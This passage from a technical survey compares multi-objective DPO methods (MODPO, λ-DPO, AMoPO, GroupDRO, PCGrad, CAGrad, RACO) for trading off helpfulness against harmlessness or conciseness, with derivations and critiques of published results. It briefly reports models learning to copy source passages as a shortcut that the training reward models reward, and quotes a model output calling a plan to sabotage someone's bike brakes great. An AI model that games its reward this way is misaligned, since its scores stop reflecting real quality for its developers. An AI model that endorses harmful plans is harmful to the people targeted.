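| HelpSteer coherence | 0.911 | 6.7% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| HelpSteer complexity | 0.095 | 20.2% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| HelpSteer verbosity | −0.162 | 22.6% | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| HelpSteer brevity | 0.162 | 77.4% | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
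| UltraFeedback instruction-following | 0.879 | 16.4% | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| UltraFeedback honesty | 0.854 | 18.1% | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| UltraFeedback truthfulness | 0.810 | 19.2% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Under greedy decoding, Tsoi and Dönmez count joint improvement at only two weights for complexity and none for brevity, presumably because the other gains were small. On HelpSteer, the correlations and conflict rates predicted the results fairly well. Correctness and coherence, which correlated highly with helpfulness and rarely conflicted with it, improved together with it at every weight. Brevity had by far the highest conflict rate and clearly traded off against helpfulness, with shorter answers at low helpfulness weights and more helpful answers at high ones.

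On UltraFeedback, both measurements suggested that the objectives were compatible, but every model scored below the reference on the second objective. In the honesty setting, helpfulness also fell at every weight. A conflict between two objectives should raise one score and lower the other, so a fall in both suggests a different problem.

The long, repetitive answers described earlier were at least part of the cause. With repetition control, honesty and instruction-following improved together with helpfulness at every weight. Tsoi and Dönmez suggest that GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback favour longer answers more than the human scores in HelpSteer do. If so, the agreeing pairs in the balance above would share a component that makes answers longer, and training on them could damage both objectives without any conflict between the two.

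Repetition control also changed the results for HelpSteer. Verbosity improved together with helpfulness at all six weights, and complexity still did at all five, although both have correlations near zero. In the last column, the conflict rate predicts the results better than the correlation does. Every objective with a conflict rate below 23% improved together with helpfulness except truthfulness, which has a rate of 19.2% and scored 0.543 to 0.574 against the reference model's 0.595. Brevity, with a rate of 77.4%, did not improve together with helpfulness.

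This comparison is also confounded. Even with repetition control, the UltraFeedback models wrote 2 to 3.5 times as many words as the reference model. Repetition control also changes the wording and content of answers, so the scores can't show whether the answers got better or ArmoRM just scores repetition lower. ArmoRM's training data also included both datasets. Tsoi and Dönmez conclude that an independent evaluator would have to settle whether the UltraFeedback objectives are compatible.

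They also looked at the effect of conflict within one setting, helpfulness and instruction-following. They kept the helpfulness pairs fixed and trained the instruction-following reward model on only the conflicting or only the non-conflicting pairs. With the non-conflicting pairs, helpfulness rose and instruction-following fell at all four weights. With the conflicting pairs, helpfulness fell slightly at all four weights, and instruction-following rose slightly at the two lowest helpfulness weights. The conflicting pairs shifted the balance towards instruction-following, but the changes were small, and the two sets of pairs also differed in size and content.

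The PKU-SafeRLHF-10K data, on which Li and colleagues found a conflict rate of 53.8%, gave a much stronger trade-off. As Tsoi and Dönmez raised the helpfulness weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, the average helpfulness reward rose at every step, from −2.24 to 8.48, and so did the harm score, from −2.37 to 13.20. They also trained models at intermediate weights, and those at 0.7 and 0.9 were less helpful and more harmful than the models at 0.6 and 0.8. With one run per weight, differences of about one point on these scales may well be noise.

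## Loss weights and margins

The simplest way to change a trade-off like this is to adjust the loss weights and retrain. This moves the resting points of the conflicting pairs and shifts the balance across the dataset, but it can't remove the conflict on any pair.

The weighted DPO loss also does not account for how much better one response is than the other. One group of methods adds this information to the loss, and another changes the weights during training.

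### A label for one objective, a reward gap for the other

*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Multi-Objective DPO (MODPO), which trains on the labels of one objective and gets the reward gap for the other from a reward model.

Let d1 and d2 again be the reward gaps on the two objectives. The developer wants to train for the weighted reward w·r1 + (1 − w)·r2. By the relation behind DPO, the best model for this reward has

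u = w·d1 + (1 − w)·d2

Solving for the first gap gives

d1 = [u − (1 − w)·d2] / w

Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators prefer a on objective 1 with probability σ(d1). Putting the right-hand side in place of d1, and the reward model's estimate m in place of d2, gives the MODPO loss for a label that prefers a:

L = −log σ([u − (1 − w)·m] / w)

For a label that prefers b, the expression inside σ changes sign. Zhou and colleagues call the term with m a margin, but m is fixed for each pair, while u changes during training. At w = 1 the loss is ordinary DPO. At w = 0 the loss would involve division by zero, so Tsoi and Dönmez instead use a DPO model trained on the second objective. They also reverse the sign of m to turn a reward for verbosity into a reward for brevity.

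If a share σ(d1) of the labels prefer a, the average loss is lowest when the expression inside σ equals d1, which means

u = w·d1 + (1 − w)·m

Zhou and colleagues prove that MODPO has the same solution as MORLHF, which is RLHF on the weighted sum of the rewards. This solution is the optimum the developer wanted.

The result depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. Doubling all the scores doubles m and moves the optimum, so w = 0.5 gives the two objectives equal influence only if their rewards are on comparable scales. In their safety experiments, Zhou and colleagues took the harmlessness reward from a model trained with DPO, so that m had the same form as u. They got similar results with a separate reward model that had an ordinary scoring layer.

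### Why one fixed label misses the optimum

Suppose the dosing schedule leads by 1 on helpfulness and trails by 3 on harmlessness, and w = 0.5. The optimum is 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · (−3) = −1, so the model should move towards the warning, but the helpfulness label goes to the schedule 73% of the time.

If the dataset contains this pair once, with the label a, the loss is −log σ(2u + 3). Its derivative is −2σ(−2u − 3), which is negative for every u, so every gradient step pushes towards the schedule. The table compares this with the average push when 73% of labels prefer a and 27% prefer b (derived here):

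| Margin u | Push towards a, label always a | Push towards a, labels vary |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.462 | 0.924 |
| −1 | 0.538 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.095 | −0.443 |
| 1 | 0.013 | −0.524 |

With varied labels, u falls from 0 to −1 and stays there. With one fixed label, the reward gap slows the move in the wrong direction but doesn't stop it. The initial gradient weight is 0.095, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO.

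More generally, if a share q of the labels prefer a, u settles at (1 − w)·m + w·ln[q/(1 − q)] (derived here), which has no finite value when q is 1. At q = 0.5 the labels carry no information, and only the reward-gap term, (1 − w)·m, remains. For objectives that have a reward but no preference labels, Zhou and colleagues assign labels at random (q = 0.5) and give the reward full weight, which makes the optimum u = m.

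Most datasets have only one helpfulness label per pair, so variation in the labels has to come from other pairs. Among 100 pairs that resemble the painkiller pair, about 73 labels would favour the response that resembles the schedule. If the model treats all 100 pairs alike, they share one margin, which settles at −1. But a large model can also learn the pairs one by one and push each margin without limit in the direction its label favours. MODPO's trade-off therefore depends partly on the model generalising across pairs.

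The stopping time also matters, because the reward gaps affect which pairs the model learns first. On an agreeing pair with m = 3, the first push is 1.905, about 20 times the push on the conflicting pair. The sign of m determines whether a pair gets a strong or weak push, so MODPO's effective weights depend on whether the objectives conflict.

Let A and C again be the summed directions of the agreeing and conflicting pairs, and let every reward gap on objective 2 have size 3. The first step then moves along A + k·C, with the following values of k (derived here):

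| Weight w on objective 1 | k in the weighted DPO loss, 2w − 1 | k in MODPO, e^(−3(1 − w)/w) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.000006 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At w = 0.2, the weighted DPO loss pushes the conflicting pairs towards the more harmless response. MODPO's loss barely pushes on them at this stage, and the model learns harmlessness from the agreeing pairs, where u has to pass 2.4 before the push drops to half its maximum. This learning can also lower u on the painkiller pair. As u falls, the push from that pair's own label grows until it balances the effect of the agreeing pairs. So the same weight can give different trade-offs, depending on how similar the pairs are and when training stops.

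The weak push on conflicting pairs may also help explain an earlier result. On data where the helpfulness and honesty labels always disagreed, ordinary DPO lowered both scores, while MODPO slightly raised them.

### Experiments with MODPO

For their main comparison, Zhou and colleagues took 10,000 pairs from BeaverTails and replaced the human labels with labels from two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. This let them score the trained models fairly with the same reward models. They trained Alpaca-7B at six weights and compared the resulting fronts at β = 0.1 and β = 0.5.

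MODPO beat both the weighted DPO loss and DPO soups. Its front was at least as good as MORLHF's, generally better on helpfulness and slightly worse on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest that MODPO partly beat the weighted loss because it learns one objective at a time, whereas the weighted loss learns from two noisy sets of labels at once. The reward gaps may also have helped, since the weighted loss uses only which response won.

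Zhou and colleagues tested their models every tenth of a pass over the data and plotted only the results that were on a front. The fronts therefore show the best checkpoints, and a model trained for a fixed time could do worse, which matters for a loss that keeps pushing the model towards fixed labels.

Another experiment used the original human labels for training, GPT-3.5 to judge helpfulness and GPT-4 to judge harmlessness. MODPO again produced a better Pareto front than MORLHF, but this experiment did not include the weighted DPO loss.

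A third set of experiments used LLaMA-7B to answer questions from a given text. One objective was overall human preference, and the other was relevance, factuality or completeness. MODPO beat MORLHF while moving a similar distance from the reference model. When the weight on human preference was low, some models learned to copy passages from the source text, which avoids unsupported claims and missing information. The reward models used in training also scored the answers, so they could reward such shortcuts.

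MODPO needed 4.0 GPU hours per safety model, compared with 13.8 for MORLHF, and 9.4 per question-answering model, compared with 34.0. A developer using MODPO still has to train a new model for each weight, but can reuse the reward model.

### Averaging preferences over a list of responses

λ-DPO, which Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, compares several responses to a prompt at once. For each objective, it takes a distribution over the responses, with larger shares for better ones. It averages these distributions using a vector of weights, λ, and trains the model to match the average. The model's own distribution gives each response a share proportional to (π(y)/π_ref(y))^β.

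With two responses, the model's share for a is σ(u), and λ-DPO becomes the weighted DPO loss with probabilities as labels. On the pair with gaps of 1 and −3, equal weights give a target of (0.731 + 0.047)/2 = 0.389, so the loss is lowest at u = −0.45 (derived here). MODPO averages rewards instead of probabilities, so its optimum for the same pair is u = −1. A very large gap has less influence in λ-DPO because it averages probabilities.

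A third response makes the difference more important. Suppose someone writes a compromise that gives general facts about the painkiller without a dosing schedule. If each objective's distribution comes from its rewards through the usual softmax formula, equal weights give these targets (invented rewards, derived here):

| Response | Helpfulness reward | Harmlessness reward | Target when averaging probabilities | Target when averaging rewards |
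|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing schedule | 4 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Warning | 0 | 4 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Compromise | 3 | 3 | 0.27 | 0.58 |

Averaging probabilities ranks the compromise last because neither objective ranks it first. Averaging rewards ranks it first.

Sun and colleagues draw λ at random during training and say that users can change it afterwards without retraining. But in their formula the model receives only the prompt, so its output cannot depend on the λ a user chooses. The loss is also linear in λ, so its average over random values of λ equals the loss at the average λ. Drawing λ uniformly is therefore the same, in expectation, as fixing equal weights (derived here).

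They trained four models on UltraFeedback and measured accuracy on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness:

| Model | DPO | λ-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B Instruct | 43.69% | 46.23% |
| Qwen 1.8B Chat | 36.84% | 39.95% |
| Llama 3-8B Instruct | 58.44% | 63.26% |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 60.52% | 61.49% |

Most of the gain seems to come from using lists. On the smallest Llama model, λ-DPO with all its weight on a single objective already averaged between 45.53% and 45.78%. Equal weights raised the average by about 0.6 points, all from WSC273, a test with only 273 questions. On the other five benchmarks combined, all four single-objective models outscored the equal-weight model.

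Sun and colleagues also tried a scheduler that favours values of λ with high predicted accuracy. They fitted a formula with 15 coefficients to only five training runs, using average accuracy on the same benchmarks they later used for testing. The scheduler raised the average from 46.23% to 46.82%. Its weights, averaged over the ten candidates they list, are about 0.20, 0.23, 0.32 and 0.25, so it amounts to nearly equal fixed weights (derived here). The weights depend on benchmark scores, not on whether two objectives disagree about a response. Accuracy on these benchmarks also can't show whether the model improved on one objective at the expense of another.

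### Weights from the model's confidence

*AMoPO* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) derives the weights from the model's token probabilities. For each objective, the method adds the objective's name and a score to the prompt, then computes the mean and variance of the model's probabilities for the tokens of the two responses. It draws a number from a Gaussian with this mean and variance, then applies a softmax to the numbers for all objectives to get weights that add to 1. Objectives on which the model is more confident tend to get more weight.

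The means can't differ much, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and the responses are the same for every objective. If two objectives have mean token probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, their weights are 0.52 and 0.48 before any randomness. With a standard deviation of 0.3 for each, a typical random draw puts the first weight between 0.42 and 0.63 (derived here), so chance affects the weights more than confidence does.

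AMoPO also replaces DPO's reward with β times the average log-probability per token and uses no reference model. In an ordinary weighted loss with equal weights, this reward would pull the two responses in a conflicting pair towards the same average log-probability per token, whereas DPO's reward would keep their odds where the reference model had them (derived here).

This situation doesn't arise in AMoPO itself, because its algorithm uses the same preferred and rejected responses for every objective. If the dataset labels the warning as preferred, the model learns to prefer it under the helpfulness prompt too, even if the schedule has the higher helpfulness score. The weights therefore change with the scale of the token probabilities but can't reflect a conflict between labels.

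Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on HelpSteer2 for helpfulness, correctness and instruction-following. GPT-4o judged the answers on two benchmarks of general instructions. SimPO in the table is a single-objective method with the same type of reward as AMoPO, and the figures are win rates in per cent:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, 7B | Arena-Hard, 7B | AlpacaEval 2, 14B | Arena-Hard, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
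| DPO | 41.5 | 56.4 | 56.4 | 66.8 |
| SimPO | 56.1 | 64.2 | 58.6 | 67.8 |
| MODPO | 52.8 | 63.4 | 55.7 | 68.8 |
| AMoPO, equal weights | 57.6 | 65.2 | 63.6 | 72.8 |
| AMoPO, Gaussian weights | 58.5 | 64.4 | 63.9 | 73.4 |

On these models, the Gaussian weights changed the win rates by less than one point. Removing the division by response length had a much larger effect, lowering AMoPO's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 58.5% to 40.5% for the 7B model. Liu and colleagues found larger gains from Gaussian weights on other models. The two win rates rose by 4.0 and 3.6 points for a 32B model, and by 7.9 and 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Gains of this size are hard to explain from the weighting rule, so repeated runs with different random seeds would be useful.

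AMoPO's headline improvement of 28.5% is misleading. It averages the relative improvements over seven baselines, one of which, ORPO, did so badly that AMoPO beat it by 163.5% on the 7B model and 122.0% on the 14B model. Without ORPO, the average is about 9.5% (derived here).

Liu and colleagues also tested objectives that can conflict. On AlpacaEval 2, the 14B AMoPO model scored 3.59 out of 4 for helpfulness and gave safe answers 85% of the time, against 3.53 and 84% for MODPO. Its answers were also rated less verbose, at 2.68 against 2.81. These differences are small, and a model rarely has to choose between helping and avoiding harm when it follows general instructions. MODPO was trained at only one weight, 0.5, so the comparison gives little evidence of the range of trade-offs either method can reach.

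### Raising the weight of the objective with the higher loss

GroupDRO takes the opposite approach to AMoPO and gives more weight to whichever objective is doing worse. DRO stands for distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the worst loss instead of the average. The update rule comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, who wanted classifiers to work on rare groups of examples. Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-DECOUPLED*, write it for objectives with one DPO loss each. After each step, every weight is multiplied by an exponential of its loss, and the weights are rescaled to add to 1:

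new w1 = w1·e^(η·L1) / (w1·e^(η·L1) + w2·e^(η·L2))

The number η sets how fast the weights change. The model then takes a step on the reweighted loss. The aim is to minimise the larger of L1 and L2.

On a single conflicting pair, this aim leaves nothing to learn:

| Margin u | Helpfulness loss L1 | Harmlessness loss L2 | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.313 | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
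| 1 | 0.313 | 1.313 | 1.313 |
| 1.386 | 0.223 | 1.609 | 1.609 |

As u rises, L1 falls and L2 rises, and the two are equal at u = 0. Changing u from 0 in either direction increases one of them, so the larger of the two losses is lowest at the reference model, where u = 0 (derived here).

The update rule also removes any preference the developer put into the starting weights. On a conflicting pair, L1 − L2 = −u, so each update changes ln(w1/w2) by −ηu. Suppose the weights start at 0.8 and 0.2, η is 0.1, and the pair reaches its resting point before each update. Then ln(w1/w2) shrinks by a tenth each time. After ten updates, w1 has fallen to 0.62 and u has fallen from 1.386 to 0.48. With further updates, w1 approaches 0.5 and u approaches 0 (derived here).

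A developer can prevent this by adding a constant to one of the losses. Sagawa and colleagues make a similar adjustment for small groups, whose training loss tends to underestimate their test loss. If L1 + k is compared with L2, the two are equal at u = k, and k = 1.386 gives the same resting point as fixed weights of 0.8 and 0.2 (derived here). The developer then has to choose k instead of the weights.

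When every pair in a dataset has both labels, agreeing pairs add the same amount to both losses, so the difference between the average losses is minus the conflict rate times the average u on the conflicting pairs (derived here). GroupDRO's weights therefore shift towards harmlessness exactly when the model has, on average, moved towards the more helpful response on the conflicting pairs. If all pairs agree, the two losses stay equal and the weights never move, so GroupDRO can't detect the kind of domination in which one objective's features supply nearly all of a shared margin.

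If the objectives have different pairs, one objective's loss can be higher for reasons such as noisier labels or harder comparisons. The rule then keeps giving weight to that objective, even though the model may have little left to learn from it.

Results from classifiers suggest why one might still want adaptive weights. Sagawa and colleagues compared GroupDRO, which adapts its weights during training, with fixed weights that gave every group equal influence. GroupDRO raised accuracy on the worst group from 88.0% to 91.4% for bird photographs, from 83.3% to 88.9% for hair colour in celebrity photographs, and from 64.8% to 77.7% for judging whether one sentence follows from another. They also show that for convex losses some fixed weights give the same solution as minimising the worst loss, but that for other losses such weights may not exist. The loss for one conflicting pair is convex in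 u, and weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give u = 0, which also minimises the worst loss.

GroupDRO's gains depended on strong regularisation or early stopping. Without either, large networks fitted every group almost perfectly, so the worst group's training loss was close to zero and GroupDRO had little to correct. On the celebrity photographs, GroupDRO and ordinary training both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. With a conflicting pair, by contrast, the larger of the two losses can never fall below 0.693.

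That limit applies only if the model sees the same prompt for both labels. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, combine the rule with DPO for groups of people who may disagree about the same responses, and add the group's name to the prompt. The model can then have a different margin for each group, so both losses can fall. They also warn that minimising the worst loss can be too conservative and reduce average performance.

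*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a less strict rule, which maximises one objective while keeping the others above chosen minimum levels. Applied to the DPO losses of the painkiller pair, a limit of 1 on the harmlessness loss would let u rise to 0.54, the same value that a helpfulness weight of 0.63 gives (derived here). The developer chooses how much harmlessness to give up, and that choice determines the weight.

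None of these rules uses the directions or lengths of the gradients. Vári-Kakas and colleagues illustrate the problem with two objectives that share an optimum and start with almost equal losses, 2.08 and 2.16. At the start, the second gradient is about eight times as long as the first (derived here), so it dominates the sum. GroupDRO barely changes the weights at first because the losses are so similar. It reached the optimum in 823 steps, compared with 1,201 for equal weights. Both methods followed the steep second objective before making slow progress on the first.

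## Correcting the gradients

Gradient-correction methods, unlike equal weights and GroupDRO, take the gradients' directions and lengths into account. At every step they compute a separate gradient for each objective and use both to choose a single update. Most come from multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks at once.

### Projection, minimum norm and conflict-averse descent

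Write g1 and g2 for the gradients of L1 and L2. PCGrad, a method from Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, checks the angle between them. If it is 90 degrees or less, both gradients stay as they are. If it is larger, PCGrad removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other, so that g1 becomes

g1 − (g1·g2 / ‖g2‖²) · g2

and g2 changes in the same way. The update combines the two results. Yu and colleagues don't think conflict is harmful on its own. In their account, the damage comes when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the loss curves sharply, because a step then helps the dominant objective less than expected and hurts the other one more.

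The two main theorems about PCGrad cover different step sizes. The first shows that PCGrad converges for convex losses if the step size is at most 1/K, where K limits how fast the gradient can change. The second gives sufficient conditions for a PCGrad step to beat an ordinary gradient step, but these require a step size of at least 2/K (derived here), which is large enough for ordinary gradient descent to overshoot.

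The older multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) finds the shortest weighted average of the gradients, p·g1 + (1 − p)·g2, with p between 0 and 1. If its length is zero, the model is at a Pareto-critical point and training stops. Otherwise, a small step in the opposite direction lowers both losses. *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018) made the method practical for deep networks. MGDA doesn't let developers choose how to weight the objectives, and the point where it stops depends on the model's initial parameters.

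Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, stays close to the average gradient g0. It chooses the vector d that

maximises the smaller of g1·d and g2·d, subject to ‖d − g0‖ ≤ c·‖g0‖

and takes a step against d. In words, it searches a ball around g0 for the step that does most for whichever objective gains least. The radius c, which has nothing to do with the conflict rate, is a setting between 0 and 1. At c = 0 the method is ordinary gradient descent, and for very large c it would turn into MGDA. Liu and colleagues prove that with c below 1, CAGrad converges to a stationary point of the average loss, whereas MGDA and PCGrad can stop anywhere on the Pareto front.

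### One conflicting pair

On the painkiller pair, g1 = −σ(−u)·v and g2 = σ(u)·v. These gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so PCGrad's projection removes both entirely and the update is zero for any u. Yu and colleagues recognised that exactly opposed gradients would stop PCGrad, but considered this unlikely in practice because small batches make gradients noisy. When two labels share a pair, however, both gradients are multiples of the same v, so they stay exactly opposed however noise changes v. Projecting only the helpfulness gradient would leave the harmlessness gradient intact, and the model would train as if the helpfulness label didn't exist (derived here).

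MGDA also gives zero and stops before the first step, because every setting of the parameters is Pareto-critical for this pair.

CAGrad does move the model if the weights are unequal. Let g0 be the gradient of the weighted DPO loss instead of the plain average, so that g0 = (σ(u) − w1)·v. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, a step against g0 from the reference model improves helpfulness and worsens harmlessness, and longer steps do more harm. The shortest step the ball allows, (1 − c)·g0, is therefore best for the objective that gains least. At c = 0.4, this reduces the initial push towards the dosing schedule from 0.300 to 0.180. The direction and the resting point, u = ln(w1/w2), stay the same. Even the slowdown would largely disappear with AdamW, which cancels any constant factor in the gradients (derived here).

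An agreeing pair has two identical gradients, and there the longest step in the ball is best for both objectives. The table gives the update for a batch containing a single pair, with PCGrad averaging its two projected gradients (derived here):

| Method | Conflicting pair | Agreeing pair |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted DPO loss | g0 | g0 |
| PCGrad | 0 | g0 |
| MGDA | 0 | g0 |
| CAGrad | (1 − c)·g0 | (1 + c)·g0 |

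With such batches, PCGrad and MGDA have the same effect as deleting the conflicting pairs from the dataset. CAGrad weights each agreeing pair (1 + c)/(1 − c) times as heavily as a conflicting one, which is 2.3 times at c = 0.4 and 9 times at c = 0.8.

### What different pairs make possible

Pairs in a larger batch have different vectors v, so a step can sometimes lower both losses even if every pair conflicts. Suppose the model has a margin of 0 on one conflicting pair and −2 on another. The average helpfulness loss is 1.41 and the average harmlessness loss is 0.41. Moving both margins to −1 lowers these averages to 1.31 and 0.31, because DPO's loss rises more steeply as a margin moves further in the wrong direction (derived here). This gain is not available at the start of training, when all margins are 0.

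Agreeing pairs leave more room. In the earlier two-feature example, the agreeing pairs had features (4, 1), the conflicting pairs had (4, −1), and 60% of pairs conflicted. Equal weights then made harmlessness worse at the first step. Here is that step under each method, with gains in a common unit (derived here):

| Method | Change in the two feature weights | Helpfulness gain | Harmlessness gain | Same direction as a helpfulness weight of |
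|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | (1.60, 0.40) | 6.32 | −0.88 | 0.50 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.4 | (1.19, 0.92) | 4.57 | −0.04 | 0.33 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.8 | (0.78, 1.43) | 2.82 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| PCGrad | (1.19, 1.42) | 4.50 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| MGDA | (0.19, 0.75) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.21 |

PCGrad, MGDA and CAGrad with the larger radius prevent the reversal. MGDA improves both objectives by exactly the same amount, but loses most of the progress on helpfulness.

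The values in the last column are defined for any two gradients. All three methods add g1 and g2 with nonnegative coefficients, so every corrected step has the direction that the weighted DPO loss would give with some other weights. The methods choose these weights afresh at each step.

In this example the reversal is also temporary. If training with equal weights continues, the margin on the conflicting pairs returns to 0 while the margin on the agreeing pairs keeps rising, and both losses fall from 0.693 towards 0.416. CAGrad approaches the same result without the reversal (derived here).

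### RACO: conflict-averse descent with DPO losses

Chen and colleagues combined CAGrad with DPO in a method called RACO, for Reward-free Alignment for Conflicted Objectives. One training step goes as follows:

1. Compute the DPO loss and gradient of each objective on the same batch of pairs.
2. Form the weighted gradient g0 = w1·g1 + w2·g2.
3. Find correction weights p1 and p2, adding to 1, that minimise G·g0 + c·‖g0‖·‖G‖, where G = p1·g1 + p2·g2.
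4. Clip each correction weight so that it is no larger than the developer's weight for that objective, giving min(p1, w1) and min(p2, w2).
5. Combine the gradients using the clipped weights, rescale the result to length c·‖g0‖, add it to g0, and step against the sum.

Without the fourth step, this method is CAGrad with the developer's weights instead of equal weights. With two objectives, the third step only requires solving a quadratic equation.

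Chen and colleagues added clipping because CAGrad protects the objective that gains least, which is often the one the developer cares about least. Their illustration has two conflicting pairs with margins of 0 and −2, as above, and weights of 0.05 and 0.95. CAGrad gives the first objective a correction weight of 0.69, and the correction points partly against g0 (cosine −0.46). Clipping reduces that weight to 0.05 and makes the correction almost parallel to g0 (cosine 0.98). On this problem, clipping speeds up CAGrad, but ordinary gradient descent is faster than both. The weighted loss starts at 0.46 and after 100 steps is 0.27 with CAGrad, 0.22 with clipping and 0.20 with ordinary gradient descent, which is almost at the minimum of 0.199 (derived here).

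Clipping has no effect if all the correction weight is on one objective, because the fifth step restores the length. A single conflicting pair puts all the weight on one objective, so RACO also takes a step of (1 − c)·g0 in that case.

#### Summaries

The main test used Reddit posts with two summaries each. One objective was quality, judged by human annotators, and the other was conciseness, for which the shorter summary always won. Of the 92,858 examples, 60% were conflicting pairs. Chen and colleagues trained all parameters of Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with RACO, with the weighted DPO loss, and with AMoPO, which sets its weights from the model's confidence.

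Each objective's score was the average of σ(log π(preferred) − log π(rejected)) over 2,000 held-out pairs. At quality weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the two baselines generally improved the objective with the larger weight and made the other worse, while RACO improved both on Qwen. On Llama at a quality weight of 0.8, all three methods improved quality, but only RACO also improved conciseness. Across five weights, RACO had the best Pareto front for both models.

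On a conflicting pair, the quality score and the conciseness score always add to 1, so the sum of the two averages can rise only through the agreeing pairs (derived here). RACO's gain must therefore have come from learning more from the agreeing pairs, relative to what it gave up on the conflicting ones.

A second summarisation test paired quality with faithfulness to the post. Separate judge models scored new summaries of 2,000 posts, so the result didn't depend on the probabilities of existing responses. RACO again had the better front, with the largest advantage at weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

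#### Safety

Chen and colleagues tested helpfulness and harmlessness on BeaverTails, using the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. Reward models scored the new answers, and RACO generally had a better Pareto front than the baselines. When harmlessness was weighted heavily, RACO was slightly less harmless than the baselines but much more helpful.

In one published example, with Gemma as the base model and a helpfulness weight of 0.8, a user says they plan to break an annoying man's bike brakes. The AMoPO model's reply calls this a great plan. The reply from the model trained with the weighted loss warns of trouble but then suggests that the man may not know how to maintain his bike. The RACO model's reply tells the user not to do it and that it is illegal.

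GPT-5.1, instructed to put harmlessness first, also compared RACO's answers with those of the baselines. At a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO won all eight comparisons, with win rates from 53.01% to 76.51%. At equal weights, three of the eight win rates were slightly below 50%, and at a helpfulness weight of 0.2, one was as low as 43.37%.

These percentages are all whole or half multiples of 1/83, which suggests that each was measured on 83 prompts, with ties counted as half a win. If so, the margin of error is about ±11 points, and most of the win rates, including the 43.37%, are compatible with no difference (derived here).

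#### Ablations

On the summaries, clipping helped most when the two objectives were weighted 0.8 and 0.2. Without it, CAGrad put a large correction weight on the objective weighted 0.2, and both validation scores were lower. At equal weights, clipping made little difference.

Changing c between 0.35 and 0.45 also had little effect, though larger values gave slightly better quality and longer summaries. When Chen and colleagues tuned c for different models, however, the values they chose varied widely: 0.4 for the Qwen and Llama instruction-tuned models, 0.7 for the Gemma one, and 0.8 for both base models.

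### Why RACO's trade-offs could be better

Chen and colleagues prove that every limit point of RACO is both Pareto-critical and a critical point of the ordinary weighted loss, so RACO and minimising the weighted loss lead to the same kind of solution. The proof assumes plain gradient descent on the full dataset and, as they acknowledge, doesn't cover training on small batches. If the two methods reach the same solutions, something else must explain RACO's better fronts.

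Unfinished training is a likely explanation. In a simplified case, the vectors of all pairs are equally long and at right angles, and 60% of the pairs conflict. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the first step of the weighted loss pushes the conflicting pairs 0.6 times as hard as the agreeing ones. CAGrad with c = 0.4 pushes them 0.22 times as hard, and clipping has no effect in this case. The weighted loss would take the same direction as CAGrad if its weights were 0.61 and 0.39 (derived here).

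With such mild weights, the simple rule predicts no reversal at this conflict rate, however long training lasts. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it predicts that the less important objective ends up worse than it started. This fits the summarisation results, in which the less important objective got worse under the weighted loss but not under RACO. But RACO has the same limit as the weighted loss, so in this simplified case enough further training would worsen that objective under RACO too.

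The extra emphasis on agreeing pairs could also move the front outwards, and a developer could create the same emphasis by giving those pairs a larger weight, without correcting any gradients. Chen and colleagues didn't run this control, which would show whether the geometry of the gradients matters or only the share of learning that comes from each kind of pair.

In real language models, a different path can also lead to a better critical point, because the losses aren't convex and may have many of them. Finally, RACO has a setting, c, that was tuned for each model, and RACO with c = 0 is the weighted loss. Choosing the best of several values of c gives RACO an advantage unless the baseline gets a similar search, for example over learning rates.

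### MGDA-Decoupled: gradients divided by their losses

Even when objectives don't conflict, plain MGDA tends to put most weight on the shortest gradient, because it looks for the shortest weighted average. That gradient often belongs to an objective that the model has almost finished learning. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addressed this in RLHF by scaling every gradient to length 1 first. On the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, Mistral-7B trained this way gave harmless answers 83.82% of the time, compared with 79.64% for plain MGDA, and was slightly more helpful. Unlike DPO on a fixed pair, RLHF trains on new answers that the model writes, so it can find some that are better on both objectives.

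Li and colleagues also offer a version that adds the unit-length gradients using weights chosen by the user. It beat a weighted sum of rewards at balanced weights and did slightly worse at weights of 0.2 and 0.8. With DPO losses on a conflicting pair, this version would have no resting point, because both unit gradients keep their length however far u has moved. The objective with the larger weight would push the margin up for as long as training lasts (derived here).

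In April 2026, Vári-Kakas and colleagues proposed MGDA-Decoupled, which divides each gradient by its loss. It finds the coefficients p1 and p2, adding to 1, that minimise

‖p1·g1/L1 + p2·g2/L2‖

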